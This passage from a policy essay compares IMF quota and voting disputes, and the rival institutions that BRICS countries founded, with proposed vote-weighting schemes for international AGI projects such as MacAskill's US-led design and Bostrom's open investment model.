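Members can probably compromise on these differences, since a formula can mix variables and they have negotiated around its results before. The harder obstacle is the American condition for holding the discussion at all. Bessent wants the case for future reviews to rest on whether the Fund needs more money, and cites the Diriyah principles in support. But the principles describe a review as an opportunity to examine both the Fund's resources and the distribution of quota shares. Bessent puts resources ahead of distribution and judges the Fund's resources sufficient, which leaves little reason to expect an increase soon.

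Without a quota increase, members could realign shares only by cutting some countries' quotas, and the treaty requires a member's consent to any change in its quota.

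## What underweighted countries did

A country whose share of IMF votes lags behind its share of the world economy can press for more votes, lend to the Fund on conditions, set up another institution, or leave. China, India, Brazil and Russia have done the first three, often at the same time, but no rising power has left the Fund over its share of votes.

### Staying and pressing for votes

The IMF's treaty lets any member withdraw at any time by written notice. Poland withdrew in 1950, Cuba in 1964 and Indonesia in 1965, and the Fund forced Czechoslovakia out in 1954 after the country withheld economic data. These departures arose from Cold War and domestic political disputes. Indonesia, which also left the United Nations in 1965, rejoined the Fund two years later.

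An underweighted member's threat to leave the IMF was never very believable, because a member gains little by leaving. Its quota is more a deposit than a cost, and it would lose its claim to future SDR allocations and normally its World Bank membership as well.

The rising powers instead asked for more votes. In September 2009 the finance ministers of Brazil, Russia, India and China (the BRIC countries, before South Africa joined) called the distribution of voting power the Fund's main governance problem. Their *Meeting of BRIC Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Communiqué* (BRICS 2009) proposed moving about 7 percent of quota shares to emerging and developing countries. A month later, ministers from a wider group of developing countries made the same demand and added that the shares should come from developed countries (G-24 2009).

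The G20 had by then settled on 5 percent. Guido Mantega, Brazil's finance minister, called that a minimum and promised to keep fighting for 7, according to the International Business Times' *BRIC demand bigger share IMF votes*. The 2010 package moved more than 6 percentage points, but only 2.8 of them came from advanced economies, about 40 percent of the 7 the ministers had wanted from those countries.

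### Lending on conditions

The financial crisis gave countries with large reserves bargaining power. By 2008 the Fund's quotas were at a record low relative to the world economy. *IMF Efforts to Increase the Resources Available to Support Member Countries* (Brau and Stedman 2014), a study for the Fund's evaluation office, found that without new loans from members, the Fund's capacity to lend would have fallen to dangerous levels by September 2009.

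The BRIC countries promised $80 billion in 2009. China was first, when its central bank agreed on 2 September to buy up to SDR 32 billion (about $50 billion) of IMF notes. IMF (2009) described this as the first such agreement in the Fund's history. Brazil and India each followed with $10 billion in early 2010. Russia also pledged $10 billion, but it does not appear in Brau and Stedman's list of the loan agreements from that round.

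| | Pledged in 2009 | Share of the enlarged credit line | Pledged in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $50 billion | 8.5% | $43 billion |
| Brazil | $10 billion | 2.4% | $10 billion |
| India | $10 billion | 2.4% | $10 billion |
| Russia | $10 billion | 2.4% | $10 billion |
| South Africa | none | 0.1% | $2 billion |
| Total | $80 billion | 15.8% | $75 billion |

The BRIC countries chose notes deliberately. A note expires after a few years and the lender can refuse to renew it, whereas a permanent contribution gives that leverage away. The BRIC ministers wrote that notes would supply money "without undermining the quota reform process". The economist Eswar Prasad had set out the same reasoning that May, but his *IMF Bonds* (2009) also listed motives unrelated to votes. The notes would count as reserves, would usually need no approval from a legislature, and would let China hold fewer dollars,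 so China gave up very little by lending.

The next step was to incorporate these loans into the New Arrangements to Borrow, the Fund's standing credit line, which was growing from SDR 34 billion to about SDR 367 billion. According to GlobalCapital's *BRICs ramp up governance reform push*, the four countries made their $80 billion conditional on more votes and decision-making power within the credit line.

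Brazil, Russia, India and China gained a joint veto over the use of the IMF's credit line within about two months. The new agreement raised the threshold for using it from 80 to 85 percent of lenders' commitments, and The Moscow Times' *BRIC Will Gain Veto Over IMF Credit Line* reported that the four would together hold more than 15 percent. Based on the commitments Brau and Stedman list, they held 15.7 percent, and China's share of the credit line was more than twice its share of IMF votes at the time. The new credit line took effect in March 2011, almost five years before the new quotas did.

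In June 2012, at the height of the euro crisis, the five BRICS countries pledged another $75 billion to the IMF. According to BRICS (2012), a note from their leaders' meeting in Mexico, the IMF could call on this money only after substantially using its existing resources. The leaders also said they were contributing "in anticipation that all the reforms agreed upon in 2010 will be fully implemented".

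Lending in anticipation of reform is a weaker position than making reform a condition of the loan. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMF contribution without representation* reported in July 2012 that the reform was already moving more slowly than developing countries wanted. Lenders nevertheless had put agreements worth $424 billion into force by April 2014, out of $456 billion pledged by all countries.

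Prasad warned in 2009 that temporary loans would let Europe keep its votes and get the money anyway. Some of the officials Brau and Stedman interviewed later wondered whether borrowing had reduced the pressure to approve the quota increase. It probably did to some extent, but withholding the loans in 2012 might not have helped much. The US Congress was holding up the reform, and a shortage of IMF funds would first have hurt indebted European countries that many in Congress did not want to help.

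So conditional lending worked where the lenders were bargaining over the loan itself, and gave them a veto over the credit line. It could not make a third party keep a promise about a different matter.

### The institutions they founded

Between 2009 and 2016, underweighted countries also set up or enlarged four institutions of their own. The Chiang Mai arrangement and the BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement lend foreign currency in a crisis, as the IMF does. The New Development Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) finance roads, power stations and similar projects, as the World Bank does.

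| | Chiang Mai arrangement | BRICS reserve arrangement | New Development Bank | AIIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force 2010, replacing swaps begun in 2000 | Signed 2014, in force 2015 | Signed 2014, opened 2015 | Signed 2015, opened 2016 |
| Size | $240 billion in commitments | $100 billion in commitments | $50 billion subscribed at first, $100 billion authorised | $100 billion of capital |
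| Votes | Mostly by contribution | Mostly by contribution | By shares, equal among founders | Mostly by shares |
| Largest share | 28.4%, held by Japan and by China with Hong Kong | 40%, China | 20% each for five founders | About 26%, China |
| Tie to the IMF | 60% of a member's limit needs an IMF programme | 70% of a member's limit needs an IMF programme | None | None |

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), China, Japan and South Korea created the **Chiang Mai Initiative** after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Han (2023) recalls in *The CMI and CMIM* that the region's policymakers believed a regional framework could have averted that crisis or contained it sooner. Their complaint was mainly about how the crisis had been handled and only indirectly about votes.

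The Chiang Mai Initiative began as currency swap agreements between pairs of central banks. MacroScan's *ASEAN Financial Safety* describes decisions under that system as slow and uncertain, which is why ministers agreed in 2009 to replace it with a single pool of $120 billion. They later doubled the pool. The New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines* explains that the pool contains no cash, only letters from the central banks promising to provide the money.

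Contributions would decide votes, and neither China nor Japan would accept less than the other. The ministers therefore counted Hong Kong's contribution with China's, which gave China and Japan 32 percent of the pool each. *Members and Voting Power* (2025), from the arrangement's research office, AMRO, lists 80 votes for Japan, 80 for China and Hong Kong together, 80 for the ten ASEAN countries together, and 41.6 for South Korea. A loan needs two thirds of the votes, about 188, so the others can overrule any one of Japan, China or ASEAN only if South Korea sides with them.

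The largest contributors can borrow the least relative to their contributions. Japan can borrow half of its contribution, while Indonesia can borrow two and a half times its own.

Members still need an IMF programme to borrow most of this money. At first a member could borrow 20 percent of its limit without one. The 2012 agreement raised this to 30 percent, with effect from July 2014, according to the International Relations and Surveillance Department's *Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralization FAQ* (2022), and an amendment in 2021 raised it to 40 percent. In Caixin Global's *Vision of an Asian Monetary Fund Becomes Clearer* (2021), the head of the research office said the latest increase felt overdue.

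Lenders want someone to judge whether a borrower can repay and to set terms the borrower may dislike. Asian governments have been reluctant to do that to their neighbours, so they leave much of it to the IMF. AMRO (2026) lists monitoring members' economies first among its functions, and the pool's tie to the IMF could loosen further as lenders come to trust AMRO's judgement. No member is known to have drawn on the pool.

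**The BRICS reserve arrangement.** This arrangement was openly linked to IMF votes. In June 2012 Sergei Storchak, Russia's deputy finance minister, told reporters that the BRICS countries might set up a joint fund as "a parallel mechanism in addition to the IMF". The Moscow Times' *BRICS Ready to Take Steps to Increase Say in IMF* (2012) presented this as a response to having too little say in the IMF. Two years later, in Fortaleza, Brazil, the five governments signed a treaty establishing the arrangement.

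China committed $41 billion, Brazil, India and Russia $18 billion each, and South Africa $5 billion. The five decide the largest questions by consensus and requests for money by weighted vote. They share 5 percent of the votes equally and divide the rest in proportion to commitments, which gives China just under 40 percent, Brazil, India and Russia 18.1 percent each, and South Africa 5.75 percent. Approving a loan takes a simple majority, so China needs the support of Brazil, India or Russia to approve a loan and cannot block a loan alone.

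A member of the parallel mechanism can borrow only 30 percent of its limit without an IMF programme. Countries that had complained for years about the IMF's governance thus made most of their own emergency lending depend on its approval. China was likely to be the largest creditor, so it had the same interest in being repaid that the United States has at the IMF.

**The New Development Bank.** The same five governments founded this bank on the same day but divided its shares equally. Each subscribed $10 billion and received a fifth of the votes. Reuters reported at the time that the negotiations had dragged on because Brazil and India resisted China's attempts to get a larger share than the others. China got the headquarters, in Shanghai, and India chose the first president.

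No single founder has a veto, but any two can block the most important decisions, which need the support of four founders and two thirds of all votes. The bank's treaty limits the power of later members by keeping the founders' combined voting share at 55 percent or more and capping each newcomer's share at 7 percent, however fast its economy grows.

China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013, and its treaty is dated June 2015. By then Britain, Germany, France and Italy had joined over American objections. The United States and Japan stayed out. Members pay in $20 billion of the bank's $100 billion in capital, and the bank can call on the rest if it needs it to meet its debts.

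Shares in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) follow GDP, but Gu and Liu explain that the members first set aside three quarters of them for Asia and Oceania, counting Russia as part of the region. China has by far the largest economy in that group, so it was allotted $29.8 billion in shares. India came second with $8.4 billion. Each founder also gets 600 votes on top of its basic votes and the votes from its shares, according to an AIIB filing with American securities regulators. Because of the basic and founders' votes, China has about 26 percent of the votes, compared with about 30 percent of the allotted shares.

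The AIIB decisions with the highest voting threshold need two thirds of the governors and three quarters of the votes, so China, with more than a quarter of the votes, can block them alone. According to the Chinese text of the AIIB's treaty, *亚洲基础设施投资银行协定*, these decisions include increasing the capital, amending the treaty and electing the president. The United States has no formal veto over the choice of the IMF's Managing Director, which needs only a simple majority. China cannot block ordinary AIIB loans or, in most cases, the admission of new members.

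Chinese officials said during the talks that they were not seeking a veto. They had been ready to provide half the capital if few others joined, and said they would let their share fall as more did. But a latecomer can normally take only shares that nobody else holds, which at the outset left 1.6 percent of the capital for new members from the region. So if Japan joined, it would not get the share its economy would have earned it in 2015. Making room for a larger share would take a capital increase, which needs China's consent. China's position is therefore protected in much the same way as the American one it had criticised.

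### Is it the weighting or the weight?

Rising powers have mostly objected to how little weight they had. None of the countries behind the 2009 communiqué, which demanded a 7 percent shift, was asking for one vote per state, and the communiqué said the IMF "is a quota-based institution and should remain so". Storchak wanted quotas to follow GDP and foreign reserves, which suited Russia and suited China even better.

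Having too few votes also gave these countries a reason to prefer consensus. In the same communiqué, the ministers opposed replacing the Fund's ministerial committee, which works by consensus, with a council that would take weighted votes. They argued that existing voting shares would make the council less representative.

The New Development Bank is the exception, with equal votes for its five founders. China's economy was larger than those of the other four combined, so China would have controlled the bank if votes had been weighted by economic size. The other four could insist on equality because the bank was worth little to China without them, at least as a statement about the world order. Equality also limited the bank's capital, because each founder could put in only as much as South Africa, whose economy was a small fraction of China's, was willing to match.

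The voting share India accepted depended heavily on the body's purpose. It insisted on equal shares in the New Development Bank, accepted less than half as many votes as China in the reserve arrangement, and took about 7.5 percent of the votes in the AIIB, where China has a veto. That was still nearly three times India's voting share at the IMF, and India has since become the AIIB's largest borrower. India seems willing to accept a smaller share than a rival that leads the body when it receives more from the body than it contributes. It is much less clear that India would do so if the benefits went mainly to the leading member.

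### Lipscy's theory of outside options

In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that whether institutions give underweighted members more votes depends on those members' outside options, meaning what they can do instead of accepting the terms offered.

Rival institutions are easier to set up in some fields than in others. Any government with money can lend for a dam, and the borrower can build it with money from the World Bank, a regional bank or a foreign aid agency. If the World Bank ignores a rising member, that member can take its money elsewhere and the Bank loses business, so members with too many votes have a reason to give some up. Crisis lending is harder to copy. It takes a very large pool of money from many countries, because neighbours often get into trouble together. Private investors also look for the IMF's approval before they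 return. An underweighted member has nowhere comparable to go, so the other members can delay giving it more votes.

The IMF and the World Bank make a good test because they began together, with nearly the same members and similar shares and voting rules. Lipscy compared them statistically and found that World Bank shares adjusted more readily than IMF shares when members' economies grew or shrank.

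Japan is his central case. By the late 1960s it had the world's second-largest market economy. It became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, after using its contributions to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries as leverage. At the IMF it stayed fifth until 1992, when a 1990 agreement among members to raise it to joint second with Germany took effect.

Japan then tried to create an outside option in crisis lending, proposing an Asian Monetary Fund of about $100 billion in 1997. The United States and the IMF opposed the plan, China did not support it, and it collapsed within weeks. The Chiang Mai arrangement that eventually emerged was smaller at first and tied to the IMF. As the theory predicts, the BRICS reserve arrangement ended up with a similar tie, whereas neither of the new development banks has one.

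The comparison between the World Bank and the IMF is imperfect. Gu and Liu note that the Bank's shares depended on the outcome of IMF quota reviews for much of its history, so the two institutions were never independent and the comparison rests on the occasions when they diverged. China's experience also fits only in part. A capital increase agreed in 2018, two years after the AIIB opened, was to raise its World Bank voting share from about 4.4 to 5.7 percent, while IMF shares have not moved since the 2010 package. But the increase only brought China roughly level with its 6.1 percent share at the IMF, still well below its economic weight. A good outside option seems to have made the adjustment somewhat faster, but not fair.

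Under the theory, a country's share in an AI project would depend on how well it could do without the project. China has developed strong models and proposed its own AI organisation, so it would have more bargaining power than a country that could only buy access.

### Do underweighted states build rival banks?

Tyler Pratt, another political scientist, tested whether having too few votes relative to their power leads countries to create new institutions in *Angling for Influence* (2021). He studied the development banks that states have founded since 1944 and measured how far the votes in existing banks had drifted from the distribution of power. A fast-growing country may found banks for many reasons, so a simple correlation could mislead. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, Pratt used the original allocation of World Bank votes, which was negotiated at Bretton Woods long before most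 of the later banks were conceived.

New banks were more likely when the gap between votes and power was wider. Pratt argues that bargaining over redistributing votes often fails because of domestic politics and because promises of future votes are hard to trust. The Fund's record since 2010 illustrates both problems. His result concerns probabilities across many banks, so it cannot establish why China founded a particular one.

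Borrowers use a rival lender once one exists. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, in *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank* (2023), compared developing countries that helped found the AIIB with others, before and after it opened. The founders then took fewer new infrastructure projects from the World Bank. This supports Lipscy's assumption that development lenders compete, but it does not show that China gained any votes because the World Bank lost business.

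### Did the delay in Congress cause the AIIB?

Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, blamed Congress for the AIIB in 2015, and many commentators agreed. The timing makes this plausible, because Xi proposed the bank a year after the target date for the IMF reform had passed, when China had reason to doubt that waiting would get it more votes.

But a Chinese think tank had proposed an Asian infrastructure bank in April 2009, before IMF members agreed on the 2010 package, as a way to use China's foreign reserves. China also had other motives. Its construction and steel companies had more capacity than the domestic market needed, and Xi proposed the bank in the same months that he launched the Belt and Road programme of infrastructure abroad. Japan and the United States had the largest shares in the existing Asian Development Bank, and China held between 5 and 6 percent of the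 votes.

The IMF reform would have been a poor substitute for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). It offered China about 6 percent of the votes in a crisis lender based in Washington, while the AIIB gave China 26 percent of the votes and a veto in a development bank headquartered in Beijing. China continued with the AIIB after Congress approved the reform, and the bank opened on 16 January 2016, ten days before the IMF amendment took effect.

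There is a stronger case that the BRICS reserve arrangement came out of the dispute over votes, because it does the same kind of lending as the Fund and Storchak made the connection himself. But the leaders ordered the first study in June 2012, four months before the reform was due, so they were reacting to the shares they had, and perhaps to the fear of a delay, but not yet to a missed deadline.

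The delay probably mattered most in recruiting other countries to the AIIB. It weakened the US argument that China should work through the existing institutions, and made it easier for US allies to ignore that argument in 2015. Without the delay, China would very likely have founded the AIIB anyway, perhaps with fewer European members.

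## Contribution-weighted voting in proposals for AI institutions

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has written the most detailed plan for an AI body that allocates votes by contribution. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his design for an American-led project and includes a draft treaty. He calls the design a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is specific enough to work out who could outvote whom.

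### MacAskill's design

The project's nine founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and large companies could buy in.

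| Holder | Share of equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries can, companies and individuals cannot |

A country is in good standing if it does not train very large AI models without the project's permission and does not attack members. Half of the 10 percent would go to these countries in equal parts and half in proportion to population.

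Under the plan, votes are allocated according to equity, and founders invest in proportion to their equity. The plan therefore sets the founders' shares first, and those shares determine their payments, much as an IMF quota determines what a member pays. The United States would hold about three and a half times as much equity as the other founders combined, although its economy is only about one and a half times as large as theirs.

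Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Its Banzhaf index would be 100 percent and every other member's would be zero. At the IMF, the United States needs other members' votes to pass anything.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on the values it is trained to follow, when to deploy a model, who is in good standing, and whether to amend the treaty.

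MacAskill's main aim is to stop any single country from controlling AI far more capable than people. He gives the United States a majority because he thinks it would not join otherwise, and because the likely alternative is American dominance with no allied say. A majority also allows quick decisions. By joining, the United States would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. He advises the other founders to form a coalition before they negotiate, since they would bargain better together.

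The design backs its votes with safeguards against seizure, because a country that could seize the system would have little reason to respect a vote it had lost. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the weights. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the shutdown switches.

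### Counting the votes

The United States and the eight other founders together hold 67 percent of the equity, barely more than the two thirds needed for a major decision. If all equity voted and the founders had no outside support, any founder with more than about a third of a percent of the equity could block the decision by voting against it.

But companies and individuals can buy equity without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 points of equity would carry votes, and the American share would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 percent. The United States could then reach two thirds on its own. In general:

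US voting share = 52 ÷ (100 − points of equity that carry no votes)

The share reaches two thirds once 22 points carry no votes, so it matters whether the 10 points for countries in good standing carry votes. The draft treaty is ambiguous. It ties votes to equity and excludes only companies and individuals, which suggests that these points would carry votes. However, it lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members receive, which suggests that a non-member's equity would not.

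| Who has bought the 23 points | US voting share if the reserved 10 points vote | US voting share if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies, all of it | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Nobody yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

The last row may be the most important. The project would sell the 23 points in stages, so it would begin with most or all of them unsold. Unless unsold equity counted, the United States would have more than two thirds of the votes on the first day, when the members would probably choose the company and agree on the limits for its AI.

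No rule in the draft treaty prevents this. The summary of the design contains a safeguard that requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would need five other founders, and any four could block it, however little equity they held. But the draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, so a United States with 67.5 percent could amend the treaty by itself.

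This is probably an oversight, since it defeats the purpose of the design. Restoring the founders' condition would fix it. So would counting all equity in the total, including equity that cannot vote, much as the IMF includes votes not cast when it applies its higher thresholds. The American share would then stay at 52 percent, and the United States would always need another 14.7 percentage points.

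The founders' condition would give a small founder far more influence than its equity would. If the eight founders divided their 15 percent by GDP, New Zealand would get about 0.2 percent, too little for a seat on the project's board, which is open only to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. But when the founders' agreement was needed, New Zealand's would count as much as Japan's.

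### Intelsat, ITER and the Seabed Authority

MacAskill based his design on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, explains that the United States could have built the network alone. It shared control to gain a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

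A member's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system, estimated from its international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, which helped the United States because its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico were included. The United States started with about 60 percent of the votes. New members could take up to 17 percent in total, which reduced every founder's share proportionally, but the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent.

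The United States still could not take the most important decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members were deadlocked after 60 days, the extra support needed for budgets, contracts, launches and the choice of satellites dropped to 8.5 percent, and the Europeans could no longer block these decisions. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

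The interim agreements also committed the members to negotiate permanent ones. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so American negotiators accepted less influence later in return for control at the start. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the country used the system.

Under those agreements, a member's votes were based on its actual use of the satellites. A country whose traffic grew could therefore gain votes without the other members' agreement, which it would need at the IMF. In an AI project, votes based on use could favour populous countries such as India, whose people might use the systems heavily even if their government had paid for little of the development.

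MacAskill's draft keeps the idea of an interim agreement. Members would settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft has no equivalent of the 40 percent cap, and the promise to renegotiate is weaker protection than it was in 1964, because AGI might extend the American lead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to give up influence. US partners might also have little bargaining power left five years after AGI.

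Allies start with more bargaining power than they had over satellites, because the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips. But AGI would matter much more to armed forces, which would make the United States more reluctant to share it.

ITER, the fusion project, protects its smaller contributors much better than the IMF does. According to Forethought, ITER's members had to adopt the weighted voting system unanimously, and they must also agree unanimously to amend the founding agreement. India, with 9.1 percent of the votes, can therefore block an amendment alone, whereas at the IMF only the United States can. ITER's budget also requires unanimity, a rule that would seriously handicap an AI project trying to keep up with private companies.

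The International Seabed Authority takes account of countries' stakes without giving any country extra votes. Its 36-member council has four groups: four large consumers of the minerals concerned, four large investors in seabed mining, four exporters and 24 developing countries. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the whole council and fails if a majority of any group opposes it, so three of the four investors can block a decision that the other 33 members support.

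At the IMF, a larger stake makes it easier both to pass proposals and to block them. On the Authority's council, a large investor is better placed to block proposals but has no extra weight in passing them. This was apparently not enough for the United States, which did not join. MacAskill's design combines the two approaches by giving the leading country weighted votes and counting founders separately to protect the others.

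### Shares that anyone can buy

A new intergovernmental organisation might take too long to set up if AGI is close. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes using ordinary company law instead. One or more companies would develop AGI, and governments, funds and private citizens around the world could buy their shares. The host country, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them.

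Bostrom, a philosopher who studies the risks of advanced AI, gives an example with three classes of share. Class A shares carry one vote each, and anyone can buy them. Class B shares carry 10 votes each and class C shares carry 1,000. The company might restrict classes B and C to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and allot class C shares to founders and other key parties.

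Under this system, an investor's share of the votes can differ greatly from its share of the capital. Suppose a company has 99 class A shares, with one vote each, for every class C share, which has 1,000 votes. The class C share then has 1,000 of the 1,099 votes, or 91 percent. Bostrom suggests that one country might be allowed to hold up to 20 percent of the shares. If those were all class A, the country would have contributed a fifth of the capital and received 1.8 percent of the votes. These numbers are only illustrations, and Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread, but a government considering such an investment should check which class of shares it would get before it considers the price.

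Unlike an IMF member, a shareholder that grows richer can buy more votes from any willing seller. The obstacle would be the host country's law. As Bostrom notes, the United States reviews foreign investments on security grounds and can cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' voting rights. American regulators could also forbid the company's product even if foreign shareholders won every vote.

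Part of Bostrom's answer is that if rich and influential people in many countries, including the United States, own shares, they will have personal reasons to oppose a seizure. This is plausible for an ordinary company but less reassuring for one whose products could decide a war. Bostrom accepts that such a company may be more exposed to nationalisation than today's arms manufacturers.

### European and Chinese alternatives

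*Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a publicly controlled European laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. Unlike CERN, the laboratory would weight votes partly by investment and require a weighted supermajority for major decisions. The proposal leaves open what share of the votes would depend on investment. If half the votes were divided equally and half in proportion to investment, a country that paid 40 percent of the costs in a group of ten would have 25 percent of the votes.

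Some strategic decisions could require a supermajority of the founders and a supermajority of all full members, much like MacAskill's second condition. CFG would also admit partial members, which would pay less, work only on less sensitive research and have no votes. Companies could advise on decisions but not take part in making them.

None of these designs is modelled on the IMF. CFG's comes closest, because it cites the European Investment Bank and the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's own crisis lender, as precedents for weighted votes. Its third precedent is the supercomputing partnership EuroHPC, whose work is closer to what an AI laboratory would do.

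Contributions could also earn something other than votes. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of countries that have substantial AI resources but cannot keep up with the United States or China on their own. Members that contributed more money, computing power, data or researchers would get more access to the resulting models and greater rights to license them. This may suit a country that mainly wants to use the systems, although access without votes gives it little protection if other members later change the terms.

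*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a China-backed organisation founded on sovereign equality, which hopes to attract states by requiring only that they be sovereign. Sovereign equality is hard to reconcile with votes in proportion to money or chips.

### What would count as a contribution?

An AI project could count several kinds of contribution, and the choice would do much to decide which countries controlled it.

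| Contribution | Possible measure | Whom it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash paid in | Rich countries, above all the United States |
| Computing power | Hours of chip time made available | The United States, then China at a distance |
| Chips and the machines that make them | Market value, or priority in supply | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan |
| Researchers | Headcount, papers or citations | Many mid-sized countries if counted by origin |
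| Model weights | Cost of training, or test results | The United States and China |
| Restraint | Large training runs not carried out | Countries able to compete alone, above all China |

**Money** is the easiest contribution to count, but nobody knows how much the project would need. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, while Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for a leading run in 2028. One percent of the cost would be $10 billion under the first estimate, which few governments could easily pay, and $66 million under the second.

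The project would also have to decide whether votes depend on what members promise or what they pay. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece could not afford both its CERN fees and its own research institutes. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) describes how CERN suspended the fees and kept Greece as a member. CERN could do this without changing any member's voting share. Under contribution-weighted voting, suspending the fees would have either reduced Greece's votes or let it keep votes that other members were paying for.

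**Computing power** would give the United States the largest share. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the country had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, compared with 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union. If every country joined and votes were proportional to capacity, the United States could pass a two-thirds vote alone. If votes were instead proportional to GDP, its 26 percent share would not be enough for even a simple majority. Weighting the two measures equally would give it 50.5 percent of the votes, very close to MacAskill's figure, and a small shift in weight toward GDP would remove its majority.

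Computing power has a common unit, the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip, but the project would need to settle who is contributing it. An American company's data centre in Norway could count for either country. Chips also wear out or become obsolete, after about four years on average according to CFG. Votes earned with them ought to expire too, or members would keep their influence long after their chips were out of use.

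**Chips and chipmaking machines** are harder to value because companies normally sell them. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that no other company can currently supply. Yet if the eight smaller founders in MacAskill's plan divided their equity by GDP, the Netherlands would get only about 1 percent. The Netherlands would contribute a promise to supply the project first, or to refuse its rivals, and neither has a market price. MacAskill deals with this by making such countries founders. He also suggests that Taiwan might get cheaper equity in return for providing chip factories, which would amount to negotiating a price.

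ITER is a partial model for such contributions. Its members supply most of their share as finished components, and they receive a credit agreed in advance for each one, whatever it costs to make. A fixed credit works for a magnet specified years ahead, but the value of a chip can change a great deal between agreement and delivery.

A voting formula could count **researchers** by nationality or by workplace, with very different results. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. This method favors other countries, since it would include an Indian-born scientist who has spent an entire career in California. Counting by workplace would presumably give the United States a much larger share.

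Curl suggests basing members' fees on their numbers of researchers or papers, so that those who benefit most pay most. Italians make up 16.1 percent of CERN's personnel and Germans 9.3 percent, so Italy would pay more than Germany despite its smaller economy. Members might try to influence hiring to lower their fees, so Curl recommends capping fees and recruiting on merit. If the same numbers determined votes, governments would instead want as many of their citizens on the staff as possible. Curl suggests keeping fees and votes separate, as CERN does.

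**Model weights** would be a valuable contribution at the start, because they would save the project from training its first system from scratch. The cost of training is a poor measure of their value, since a developer that trained an equally good model for less money would earn fewer votes. Test results are a better guide, but they go out of date quickly as new models appear. Most of the strongest models belong to companies, so a government would have to buy or commandeer them before it could contribute them. A developer that had already released its weights to everyone, as several Chinese companies have, would have a weak claim to votes in return.

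Restraint may be the most valuable contribution, because the project is meant to be the only one of its kind. MacAskill's plan rewards it with the 10 percent of equity for countries in good standing, and the draft treaty makes it measurable by banning training runs above 10^27 arithmetic operations without permission. Inspectors could in principle check compliance from the number of chips in use and how long they run.

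The reward, however, does not depend on how much a country gives up. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 percent of the equity, almost all of it for its population, and possibly no votes. India would receive about the same for giving up much less. A fairer payment would depend on what each country could otherwise have built, which nobody can observe. Such a payment would also give governments a reason to build up their AI programmes before joining, so that they had more to give up.

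## Would rising powers accept a junior share in an AI body?

China, India, Brazil and Russia have stayed in the IMF with a smaller share of the votes than they think they deserve. Supporters of a joint AI project could take this as a sign that rising powers would accept a junior share, but sceptics could point to the banks and funds that the same countries set up while they waited for more votes.

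### Two arguments from the same history

The hopeful argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rising powers stayed in the Fund although they had a junior share of the votes.
2. They stayed because membership paid, members could revise the shares, and the alternatives were weaker.
3. An AI body would have the same three attractions.
4. Rising powers would therefore accept a junior share in it.

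The opposing argument starts from the same events:

1. IMF members promised to revise the shares but did so late.
2. While underweighted countries waited, they built alternatives.
3. In AI, shares would go out of date faster and alternatives already exist, so rising powers would turn to them sooner.
4. They would therefore refuse a junior share, or accept one only while building something of their own.

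Both arguments are historically accurate. Rising powers stayed in the IMF while building alternatives, which they could do because the IMF never stopped its members from lending through other institutions. An AI forum could allow its members similar freedom, but members of a project like MacAskill's would give up training very large models on their own. China would have to stop the work that gives it bargaining power, and the IMF has never asked a member for anything comparable.

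### Why they stayed in the Fund

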